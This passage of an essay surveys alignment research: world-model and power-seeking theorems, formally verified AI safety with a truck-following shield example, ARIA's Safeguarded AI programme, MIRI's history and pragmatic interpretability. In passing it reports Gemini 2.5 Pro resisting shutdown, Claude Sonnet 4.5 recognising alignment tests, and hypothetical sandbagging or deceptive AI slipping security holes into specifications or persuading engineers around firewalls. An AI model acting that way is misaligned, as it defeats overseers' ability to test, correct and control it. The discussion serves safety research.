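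*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that chose between A and B by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing. The error bound is also looser, rising from 0.06 to 0.10 in the first row of the table.

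Cifuentes also found simpler questions that work for non-random agents. Suppose p is again 0.3. An optimal robot would rather bet on three failures in a row (probability 0.34) than on one opening, and on one opening than on four failures in a row (0.24). Those two choices show that p is between 0.28 and 0.32.

Cifuentes's version holds even if the agent can't see anything. Cifuentes explains that this is less impressive than it sounds because the observer states the goals in terms of the true states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal and know nothing about its world. There is also no time limit, so after choosing A or B the agent can wander at random until it reaches the door. The result might fail if delay were penalized.

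*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average and tests agents on predictions of what they will observe. Suppose the better of two bets wins 75 per cent of the time and the other wins 25 per cent. An agent that wins 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent must choose the worse bet 15 per cent of the time, since 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.675 = 0.9 × 0.75.

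Suppose two different histories are equally common and call for opposite bets. If the agent's memory is the same after both, it will bet the same way and be right 50 per cent of the time on average, a third below the best possible rate. An agent that does better must remember something that distinguishes the histories. This constrains the agent's memory as well as its choices, but Nayebi stresses that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test.

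### Does a real system qualify?

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can get from every state to every other state. This excludes worlds where something can be permanently destroyed, such as Kosoy's example of a button that destroys the agent. The outcomes that safety researchers most want to prevent are also irreversible. Richens and colleagues further assume that the transition probabilities stay fixed, which they don't in a market where competitors adapt.

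The recovery procedure needs about n|A||S|² questions, where n is the number of attempts per question, |A| is the number of actions and |S| is the number of states. The test environment has 20 states and five actions, so with 50 attempts per question it would need about 100,000 questions. A system of 20 light switches has more than a million states, and would need about 275 trillion questions with the same number of actions and attempts. Richens and colleagues call for more scalable methods.

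The observer must also be able to describe the states to the agent. In the diamond vault, the observer would have to ask for "the diamond is in the room" without the agent interpreting it as "the camera shows the diamond". This is the same problem that made eliciting latent knowledge difficult, and the theorem doesn't remove it. The agent must also pursue the goals it receives. A sandbagging agent could choose the wrong button, and the observer would recover a false model.

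Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the environment. An enormous table listing the right first action for every goal would also contain this information, although nothing in it makes predictions. Richens and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that an agent uses its model to plan. Their procedure for recovering the model is a black-box method, so it doesn't reveal where in a network the model is.

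Finding knowledge inside a network requires white-box methods fitted to that network. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) on a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The transformer's activations contained a representation of the board, and when the researchers altered it, the predicted moves changed to match. A similar probe might find knowledge in an agent that plans too badly to satisfy the theorem, but researchers may have to refit the probe when the network changes.

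Researchers can also infer little about what a system will do from its world model. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any objective that depends on the same variables. An honest agent and a deceptive one could therefore have the same model of how their operators respond to lies.

### Power-seeking

To study agents whose objectives are unknown, Alex Turner and his colleagues define an agent's power in a situation as roughly how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible objectives (*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, 2019). Suppose each final outcome has a random value between 0 and 1. An agent that can reach only one outcome gets 1/2 on average, one that can choose between two gets 2/3, and one that can choose among three gets 3/4.

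The central argument relies on counting. Suppose an agent can let people switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Any four different values can be assigned to these outcomes in 24 ways. Being switched off is best in 6 of them, and staying on is best in the other 18. For most objectives, then, an optimal agent that cares only about the final outcome avoids being switched off. The theorems generalise this to environments where one action leaves the agent with a matching copy of the options that another action would leave, plus extra ones.

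An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. The paper's appendix gives an example in which one action leads to a situation with a power of 3/4 and an alternative leads to one with 2/3, but the first action isn't more likely to be optimal.

The theorems apply to optimal behaviour in a finite environment that the agent fully observes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends part of the result to near-optimal behaviour. But developers don't choose objectives by shuffling values among outcomes. They could deliberately choose one of the six cases in which being switched off is best, though they would still have to get the system to adopt it.

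Turner has since warned against using these theorems to predict what trained systems will do. Reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce an optimal policy, and the system may not pursue the reward at all. The network in his diamond example, for instance, might come to value diamonds instead. Predicting power-seeking would require evidence about which goals training tends to produce, not just a count of possible objectives.

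### Concepts that different systems should share

Even if every capable system has a world model, people may not understand the concepts it uses. In their work on natural latents, Wentworth and David Lorell try to prove that some concepts must appear in very different systems. For example, if two large batches of flips come from the same biased coin, either batch is enough to estimate the bias accurately. Given the bias, neither batch provides further information about the other. A quantity with both properties is a natural latent. In symbols, if X₁ and X₂ are the batches and Λ is the bias, Λ is approximately a function of either X₁ or X₂ alone, and P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) ≈ P(X₁ | Λ)P(X₂ | Λ).

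Suppose an alien system describes the coin atom by atom. If its description Λ′ also accounts for everything the two batches have in common, then Λ′ must approximately determine Λ. The system may have no separate entry for the bias, but anyone who could read its description could work out the bias.

This is relevant to Christiano's worry about a predictor that describes the world in terms of atoms. If "diamond" is a natural latent, the predictor's description contains enough information to determine whether the diamond is there. The proof requires the two systems to make the same predictions about the same observable parts of the world, and the concept must meet both conditions at least approximately. "Diamond" may well do so, since each of many separate glimpses of a stone reveals that it is there. It is much less clear that "deception" does. Even if a concept qualifies, a researcher would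 still have to find the relevant information in the network's activations.

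## Can a system be proved safe against a formal specification, whatever is inside it?

An operator who can't find out what an AI knows about a diamond can still refuse to act on any plan that comes without a proof that the diamond stays in the vault. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches built on this idea. Each approach has three parts:

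- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A formal specification defines exactly which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The strongest proofs show that the system can never violate the specification. Others limit the probability that it will. If 𝓜 is a set of world models and φ is the specification, the guarantee is

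P_M(the system violates φ) ≤ ε, for every M in 𝓜.

Designers who aren't sure how the world works can use many models of it, and the proof then has to cover all of them.

The inequality contains no weights or layers. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the AI to be produced by any method, and the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the AI. The AI, or another system of any design, can also supply the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues say a checker can be written by humans in a few hundred lines of code. People have to trust that code, but they don't have to trust or understand the system that wrote the proof.

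### Two metres behind a truck

Suppose an AI drives a vehicle behind a truck on a single-lane road. The specification is that the gap between them never falls below 2 metres. Every half second, the AI chooses an acceleration between −6 and 3 m/s². A checker, which researchers call a shield, either passes on this command or makes the vehicle brake at 6 m/s².

The world model makes three assumptions:

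1. The sensors report the gap and both speeds correctly.
2. The vehicle follows the checker's commands and can always brake at 6 m/s².
3. The truck never reverses and never brakes harder than 8 m/s².

The truck driver may do anything within those limits. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people this way, with a set of possible behaviours, without predicting which one they will choose.

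A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v stops after v²/2b metres. If the gap is g and the truck's speed is u, the back of the truck will therefore come to rest at least g + u²/16 metres ahead of the vehicle's present position. If the AI commands an acceleration a, the vehicle travels v/2 + a/8 metres in the next half second and reaches a speed of v + a/2. The checker allows the command only if the vehicle could still brake in time after that:

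v/2 + a/8 + (v + a/2)²/12 + 2 ≤ g + u²/16.

Suppose both are travelling at 20 metres per second with a gap of 22 metres. The truck needs at least 25 metres to stop, so it will stop at least 22 + 25 = 47 metres ahead, and the vehicle must be able to stop within 45 metres.

| Commanded acceleration (m/s²) | Metres travelled in half a second | Metres needed to brake after that | Total | Checker's response |
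|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 10.25 | 36.75 | 47.0 | Brakes instead |
| 0 | 10.00 | 33.3 | 43.3 | Allows it |
| −6 | 9.25 | 24.1 | 33.3 | Allows it |

The vehicle starts at least 2 metres behind the truck, at a speed from which braking at once would maintain that minimum gap. The checker allows a command only if braking will still be enough half a second later, whatever the truck does. When it blocks a command, the vehicle begins the braking already known to be safe. Braking therefore remains enough to keep the gap after every half second, for as long as the vehicle drives. The gap also stays at least 2 metres between checks, because in the worst case the truck brakes harder than the vehicle, so the gap is smallest at the beginning or end of the manoeuvre.

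This argument holds for any AI driver, whether it is a transformer, a random number generator or a design nobody has thought of yet, and even if it is trying to crash.

The condition "the gap is at least 2 metres and would stay so if the vehicle braked now" is a certificate because it is true at the start, every permitted step keeps it true, and the specification holds whenever it is true. In a harder problem, an untrusted AI could search for a certificate and the checker could test whether it has those three properties. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann expects this division of labour to help with systems too complicated for people to write certificates by hand.

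If the world model includes chance, the certificate can be a quantity V that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never rises on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most V's starting value. If V starts at 0.001, for example, the risk is at most 1 in 1,000.

### When the assumptions fail

The proof would not guarantee safety if worn brakes could slow the vehicle at only 4 m/s². The vehicle would then need 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and the truck might be at rest 47 metres ahead. A crash could also happen if the truck hit a bridge and stopped instantly, or if the vehicle's image classifier failed to detect the truck.

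A more conservative model could allow for the bridge by assuming that the truck might stop instantly. At a steady 20 metres per second, the checker would then require a gap of 45.3 metres instead of 20.3. The vehicle would be safer, but other drivers would keep pulling into the gap, and the single-lane model doesn't cover that. The specification also leaves out the car behind, and it doesn't require the vehicle to move, so a vehicle that never left the depot would satisfy it.

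Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including in the guarantee the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε per step, a system proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. An hour of driving contains 7,200 half-second steps. With ε at one in a million, the guarantee allows a 0.7 per cent chance of failure per hour, which is far too high for a car. Reducing ε to one in a billion lowers the limit to about seven in a million per hour, but somebody has to establish that ε is that low. Testing alone would take about 48 years of driving without an error. The proof removes the need to test the AI's choices, but the assumptions about brakes, sensors and trucks still need evidence.

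Designers can also add a monitor that checks the assumptions while the system runs. If the monitor detects that the brakes are weaker than expected, a backup system can take over. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the backup must be able to reach a safe state, since switching off the controller of a moving car is dangerous.

### Proofs about a network's weights

Researchers can instead try to prove something about a neural network directly. Suppose a network receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Researchers want to prove that y never exceeds 0.5. Bounding each term separately shows only that y is at most 1, because the first term is at most 1 and the second is at least 0. A verifier can prove the tighter bound by considering two cases. If x is at most 0.5, the second term is zero, so y = x, which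 is at most 0.5. If x is larger, y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

Every ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with n of them may have up to 2ⁿ. Verification tools avoid examining most of these. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved properties of networks with 300 ReLUs each, designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Researchers have held a yearly competition for such tools since 2020. But a leading language model has billions of weights, and any proof about it would have to be redone after further training. A new kind of layer might also need a new tool, but neither change would invalidate the proof about the truck.

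The two methods also prove different things. Without a world model, a verifier can only relate a network's outputs to its inputs, for example by showing that the network commands braking whenever the reported gap is short. It cannot show that the vehicle will then avoid the truck, because that also depends on the brakes and the road. The Alignment Research Center's mechanistic estimates would be a weaker substitute for either kind of proof, because an estimate can be lower than the true failure rate.

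A third possibility is to replace the network with ordinary code. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automatic tool analyzed the network and wrote a Python program that did the same thing. His group then proved in the verification language Dafny that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including ones absent from the training data. The finished program contains no network, but extracting it requires working out what the original network does, so this step may not carry over to another architecture. Tegmark calls the case a toy example, and nobody has a comparable program that does what a large language model does.

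### Verified software

Formal verification has been most successful with conventional software. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access). When its developers announced their proof in 2009, seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C code and the proof about 200,000. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later used seL4 and other verified components in its HACMS programme. Ammann reports that these components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a helicopter.

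This is good evidence that proofs can protect important software, but it also shows how much work they have taken. The seL4 proof has about 23 lines for each line of code, and Ammann acknowledges that the effort has historically scaled badly with a system's size.

Verified software has also failed when attackers exploited something the model left out. Dalrymple and colleagues mention attacks that used the physical properties of the hardware. A proof about a program normally assumes that memory keeps whatever the program stores in it, but in some chips, repeatedly reading one row of memory can change bits in the next row. Dalrymple and colleagues would extend the proofs to processors, sensors and memory, with physical models of each. That would make such attacks harder but add more assumptions to check.

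### Biology, harm and people

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that most of the real world is much harder to model than software because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he thinks it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about starting conditions for strong proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They note that a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

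How serious the problem is depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as one of several easy early projects, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the machine only has to compare strings of letters. They also propose an AI that could verify that any given sequence's risk is below a limit, which would take a model of how molecular structure causes disease. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic, says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals demand "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He adds that scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. The list of sequences could be ready much sooner, but it would miss a new pathogen designed by an AI, which worries safety researchers more.

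Defining "harm" is at least as hard as modeling disease. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the specification would need a detailed model of the user's life. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. But the verifier would then need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs, and finding one is an unsolved problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge. The verifier would probably also need access to the chatbot's internals, which would make the method much less general.

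Designers could specify something easier to measure, such as the number of users who later go to hospital. But a capable system searching for the best plan the verifier will accept may find one that keeps people out of hospital and harms them in some other way. The verifier would still be working correctly, since every proof it accepted would be correct. The more capable the system, the more exact the specification has to be.

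One reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is that many useful systems, such as aircraft controllers and medical devices, have narrow jobs for which engineers already write specifications routinely. They also argue that an AI can pose a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would be impossible in a world too chaotic to model. This second argument is a reasonable answer to the claim that no adequate model can exist, but it doesn't show that people could write one down or read it. Richens and colleagues have a procedure for recovering a world model from an agent's choices, but it takes too many questions to be much help except in small environments.

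Another argument is that an AI's surroundings may be easier to model than the AI itself, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than the strategy of a good player. I find this convincing for chess and for trucks on single-lane roads. But there is no such set of rules for people, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an artificial general intelligence. Their solution is to assume that people might behave in a wide range of ways and require safety in every case, as with the truck driver. This can be restrictive. Allowing for the truck to stop instantly more than doubled the gap, and a chatbot that had to be safe whatever its users did with its answers could say very little.

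Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that developers would accept the restrictions. He supports using AI to write verified software, but considers it uncompetitive as a substitute for building generally capable AI. In a comment on Dickson's post, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, agrees with most of Dickson's specific points but draws a different conclusion. He expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade, along with AI systems that are much better at mathematics, so he thinks the slow past adoption of formal methods is a poor guide to the future.

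### ARIA's change of plan

The largest attempt to put the scheme into practice has changed direction since it began. ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, started its Safeguarded AI programme in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the budget as £59 million, and the programme is due to end in 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received funding to work on applications, including planned work on energy networks and clinical trials.

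In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop machine-learning systems for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each new leading model had been more capable than he expected, so most of the abilities the project was meant to develop would probably arrive without it. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. It later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus.

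Nora Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, gives another reason in the 2026 plan: timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient. ARIA has chosen eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million. Their goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and an outside group attacks what they build.

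| Part of the programme | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Theory | 22 projects, of which 15 were active and seven closed in August |
| Machine learning | Cancelled |
| Physical applications | First projects continue to their planned end, with no second round |
| Cybersecurity | Eight projects funded, with a further call open from September |

The closed theory projects include one led by Vanessa Kosoy on learning-theoretic AI safety. The active ones include work on certificates like V above. The programme's practical results so far are modest, and none yet amounts to an advanced AI doing important work under the kind of guarantee ARIA first had in mind. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and is now working with companies to test AI tools.

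The new focus partly answers Dickson. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A firewall's surroundings consist mostly of data packets, which are far easier to specify than cells or people. Such a firewall would block the same attacks whether a person, a transformer or some later kind of AI launched them. But it would protect only one route into the system. An AI that persuaded an engineer to change the settings wouldn't have to break through it.

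### When AI writes the proofs

ARIA's new plan depends on AI making proofs much less work to write. AI systems already write large programs. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. At seL4's ratio of proof to code, proving that toolkit correct would take about 370,000 lines of proof, more than people would normally write for such a program. Many copies of an AI could work on different parts at once, and the proof checker would reject their mistakes.

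Proofs are also a good training signal. A program can pass tests by handling only the tested cases, but a proof has to cover every case, so Dalrymple expects a proof checker to be harder to exploit than tests. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training an AI solely on mathematics and computer science and letting it act only through a theorem prover. The AI could become an expert at proofs while knowing little about the outside world, which would limit what it could do if its goals were bad.

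Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help if the specification is wrong, though. Suppose a company asks an AI for a sorting program and a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The company also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and no proof checker could have detected that omission. Ammann makes the same point about large systems, arguing that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine.

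Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI could also help with this by suggesting specifications, criticising them and producing cases in which two candidates disagree. For the vehicle, it might describe a busy road where braking hard keeps the truck 2 metres away but causes a crash behind. An engineer who saw that case would know to add the car behind to the world model.

The same AI help could introduce errors that no proof would catch. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to replace old, insecure software by inferring what the code was meant to do and then writing a verified version. If the AI mistook a security hole for an intended feature, it would include it in the specification, and the new program would be verified with the hole in place. A deceptive AI could do this deliberately. The programme's benefits depend partly on how reliable its AI assistants are, so Ammann lists as an open question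 how well alignment methods will work after large gains in ability or a change of paradigm. The checker can verify a proof whatever the architecture of the AI that wrote it, but people who let that AI draft the specification need some other reason to trust it.

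## What does generality cost in tractability and relevance?

The proof about the truck covers any AI driver, but nobody can write a comparable specification for a chatbot. When research is meant to outlast an architecture, the general problem may be too hard to solve, or researchers may solve it and learn little about the system somebody actually builds.

The Alignment Research Center's main risk is that its problems prove too hard to solve, and Christiano gives its most ambitious goals only about a 10 per cent chance of success. LIME and SHAP have had more trouble with relevance, since they run on almost any model but often leave people no better at judging it. A project has to overcome both problems to help, so if researchers have a 20 per cent chance of solving a general problem, and the solution then has an even chance of being informative about the final system, the project has a 10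 per cent chance of helping.

### Principles that outlast a paradigm

John Wentworth, who proposed selection theorems, thinks general work is worth its difficulty because narrow work goes out of date quickly. In 2022 he noted that attention had moved over the previous ten years from image classifiers to image generators and then to language models. He expected the next paradigm, or set of shared methods and assumptions, in less than five years and advised researchers to look for principles that would survive the change.

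His model is Emmy Noether's 1918 theorem that every symmetry in the laws of physics comes with a quantity that stays constant. If the laws are the same at all times, for example, total energy doesn't change. Noether's proof worked only for classical physics, but the principle still held in quantum mechanics. Principles like this also helped physicists find quantum mechanics by narrowing the range of possible laws.

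Wentworth therefore uses probability theory to look for results that a better framework would probably reproduce, rather than trying to guess the next paradigm. He knows that probability theory can't account for mathematical abstractions such as addition.

He contrasts this with the work of Chris Olah's interpretability group, which studied image networks in detail and then, in his view, had to start almost from scratch on transformers. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that the group had made fast progress on transformers and that the idea of circuits still applied. The later experiments on Mamba partly support the commenter, since several tools worked on it, but researchers had to find the components of each circuit again.

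Wentworth's forecast looks poor if a paradigm means an architecture, because most leading language models are still transformers nearly five years later. It looks better if the reinforcement learning that produced today's reasoning models counts as a new paradigm.

Wentworth's essay *So You Want To Make Marginal Progress* compares research to friends planning a drive to a hotel in Los Angeles. While Alice works out the main route, the others work on smaller problems. Planning every turn of the coast road is wasted effort if Alice picks the inland motorway, but finding out where to park at the hotel helps whichever route she picks. Wentworth thinks alignment has a central problem like Alice's, and that until somebody solves it, other researchers should look for contributions that fit many possible solutions.

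### Do fields need a central breakthrough?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that many fields have no single bottleneck. In deep learning, better data, training algorithms and chips mostly combine without interfering. If three improvements each make training 1.5 times as efficient, together they make it about 3.4 times as efficient. His other examples are medicine, mechanical engineering and computer chess. New paradigms have made earlier work obsolete in all these fields, but he doubts that this will necessarily happen in AI safety before AI can replace human researchers.

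Wentworth answered that small steps work in deep learning because somebody has already solved its central problem. He considers it obvious that new paradigms will arrive before superintelligence, even if AI systems do most of the research by then. People would have to judge whether the AI systems' safety research will hold for later systems. If they can't, they may accept what he calls "slop", work that looks fine on a shallow review but isn't.

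Greenblatt thinks people could instead check an AI's judgement in other ways and then trust it with the decision. He guesses that careful use of current methods could bring the risk from handing over to superintelligence down to perhaps 25 per cent, possibly well below that. This is still an enormous risk, but Wentworth has trouble naming any current alignment technique that would plausibly work on such a system.

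They are closer on how to act under uncertainty. Another commenter argued that someone who is 65 per cent sure which road Alice will choose can reasonably plan for that road. Wentworth agreed, and said the hard case is when nobody knows what the roads are. AI is somewhere in between, since researchers can already experiment on diffusion models and internal reasoning, but not on the learning algorithm that Byrnes expects, because nobody has discovered it.

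How sure a researcher needs to be also depends on what counts as success. One participant, who sees alignment as many small problems, would judge a partial solution by its chance of being used in later work, and thought a 20 per cent chance was enough to justify a person's time. The same participant thought a 1 per cent chance was enough for someone who sees a few central problems and asks whether the work will be part of the final solution.

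### MIRI's record

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the longest-running example of general research in AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He later decided this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. According to MIRI (2024), it began to focus on agent foundations in 2013.

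Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and decide. Standard theory treats an agent as separate from its environment, the way a chess player is separate from the board. A real AI runs on a computer that is part of the world it acts on. It may have to predict its own behaviour or consider changes to its own code, and it can't hold a complete model of a world that contains it. MIRI's researchers wanted a theory that covered such agents, whatever their architecture.

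Their best-known result is probably logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. It addresses a gap in probability theory, which assumes a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. For example, the definition of π determines whether its 10¹⁰⁰th digit is a 7, so an ideal reasoner would give that claim a probability of either 0 or 1. A reasoner that can't calculate the digit would more sensibly give it 10 per cent.

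Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a market where a share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true. The prices must be good enough that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose shares in "this digit of π is a 7" kept selling for 20 cents, for one distant digit after another. About a tenth of these claims would be true, so a trader could profit without limit by selling the shares. The price must therefore approach 10 cents.

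Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets this condition, so they solved the problem despite its generality. However, the solution has limited practical relevance because the algorithm is far too slow to use and its guarantee concerns the long run. It gives no practical way to tell whether a particular language model's beliefs are reasonable today.

In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a new programme that looked for ways to build alignable AI without relying on methods like gradient descent. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that this programme had "largely failed". He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. Progress had also been too slow, given how soon he thought AGI might arrive. MIRI continued to support its separate agent foundations research on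 a smaller scale.

MIRI's 2017 programme was not general across architectures, even though it rejected the dominant paradigm. It could matter only if its own foundations worked and somebody used them to build the first AGI. MIRI kept most of the research private, so outsiders can't easily tell which of Soares's explanations is right.

By early 2024 MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of research. It wrote that the field had made little progress relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI". In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. MIRI added in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it had become relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations, reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated the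 team as part of this change. At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) said it still supported some alignment research.

Some people inside MIRI saw its research more favourably. A dissenting note in the 2024 strategy update argued that research was still MIRI's greater advantage, and that its experience with agent foundations could help develop safety standards. In a comment on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee speaking personally said the agent foundations team had seemed "a slam dunk at the time" and many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. This influence may be valuable, but it is hard to connect to the safety of any particular system.

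MIRI's experience is good evidence that general theory can take more time than its supporters have. It is much weaker evidence that the money should have funded work on existing architectures instead, because MIRI was pessimistic about most of that work too.

### The pragmatic alternative

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued in *Pragmatic AI Safety* (2022) that research without an established paradigm doesn't scale well to many researchers. A funder who wants to add 500 people to the field may find few who can make progress on the foundations of agency, but many who can run machine-learning experiments. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted to use the machine-learning community's experience of solving technical problems while avoiding safety work that makes AI more capable, and they meant this to complement other approaches.

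In late 2025 Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind made a stronger case for pragmatism, based on its own disappointments. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. That goal was ambitious but not especially general, since a full account of one transformer might do little to explain its successor. The team's argument still applies to general theories, because it concerns how researchers can tell whether they are making progress.

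To address this, the team uses proxy tasks, which are tasks on current models with measurable results that should track progress towards a more distant goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives sparse autoencoders as an example of research without proxy tasks. The team spent much of 2024 on these tools, and researchers could measure how accurately they reconstructed a network's activations, but nobody knew how much accuracy was enough or what a small improvement made possible. The team also tested the practical prediction that probes built on sparse autoencoders would work better on unfamiliar data, and found it mostly false.

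Nanda's main example of success, also used in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 per cent, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers then used steering to suppress this awareness, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than simple steering. The steering itself could have caused some of the misaligned behaviour, though Nanda's team doubts it.

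Proxy tasks can also mislead. The team warns that a lie detector might score perfectly by catching models that write "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception. Some of the team's preferred methods also depend on features of current models. To find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down, the team read the model's reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once they clarified that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. If the model had reasoned in internal vectors instead of text, they could still have changed the instructions, but they would have needed another way to find the explanation.

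The team considers detecting deception in such models extremely important but thinks future versions are too uncertain to study productively. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's experiments on Coconut and CODI suggest that some useful work is already possible, at least on small models.

The team says nearly all empirical safety work would become less attractive if AGI turned out to be wildly different from an LLM. But it expects the first truly dangerous systems to look fairly similar to LLMs if they arrive soon. It also argues that researchers who try hard to understand the best current models can adapt as those models change. Researchers who want more lasting results could study topics that have stayed relevant across architectures, such as superposition, in which a network uses overlapping patterns to store more concepts than it has neurons.

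### What pragmatism might miss

A commenter named Richard objected that people can rarely predict the uses of a major scientific breakthrough. He argued that Newton couldn't have planned his research around how mechanics would affect the world, and would have done worse by considering only projects likely to prove useful within ten years. Richard also complained that much of AI safety no longer even aims to solve misalignment. He later clarified that he was mainly criticising other work, which he considered less relevant than pragmatic interpretability.

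One commenter replied that small improvements account for the vast majority of progress, and that people can substantially reduce AI risk without understanding intelligence from first principles. Another pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that safety researchers now worry about.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when researchers compare interpretability tools with black-box methods that take few resources, they keep the tools that score well, whether or not those tools produce understanding. This could be a serious problem for research on unknown systems. A crude tool might score best on every current model but yield nothing useful once the architecture changes, while a lower-scoring tool might have led to a principle that still applied. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* suggests judging an approach separately on whether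 it is useful now and whether it is likely to lead to better approaches.

Nanda's team accepts that basic science may produce the most important discoveries and wants part of the field to pursue it, though its members disagree about how large that part should be. They recommend checking exploratory work against a proxy task after a limited period, often two weeks, but allow longer for research with slow feedback, such as developing new architectures. A researcher can continue after the check, but should do so deliberately. Noether's theorem would have had trouble passing such a check if the proxy task had been a problem in quantum mechanics.

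Each side suspects that the other's approach is already too common. Richard thinks most of the safety field has given up on fundamental progress, while Nanda's team thinks most interpretability researchers prefer curiosity-driven science, though it finds this hard to measure. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists pragmatic interpretability as a separate research agenda, but this doesn't directly show how much effort goes into architecture-general work, because one agenda can include both general and architecture-specific work.

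Budgets have the same limitation. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 and received $4.38 million from the funder Open Philanthropy that year, but both figures cover the whole organisation.

### Dividing ten projects

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a funder might choose between specific and general projects. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the architecture changes so much that specific work becomes worthless. Otherwise, each specific project has a 40 per cent chance of success. Each general project has a 10 per cent chance in either case. Once the architecture is known, the projects succeed or fail independently, and the funder needs only one success.

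With s specific projects and g general ones, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9^g × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6^s).

The table shows how much each new project adds to this chance if all the earlier ones were specific.

| New project | Gain if specific | Gain if general |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.200 | 0.100 |
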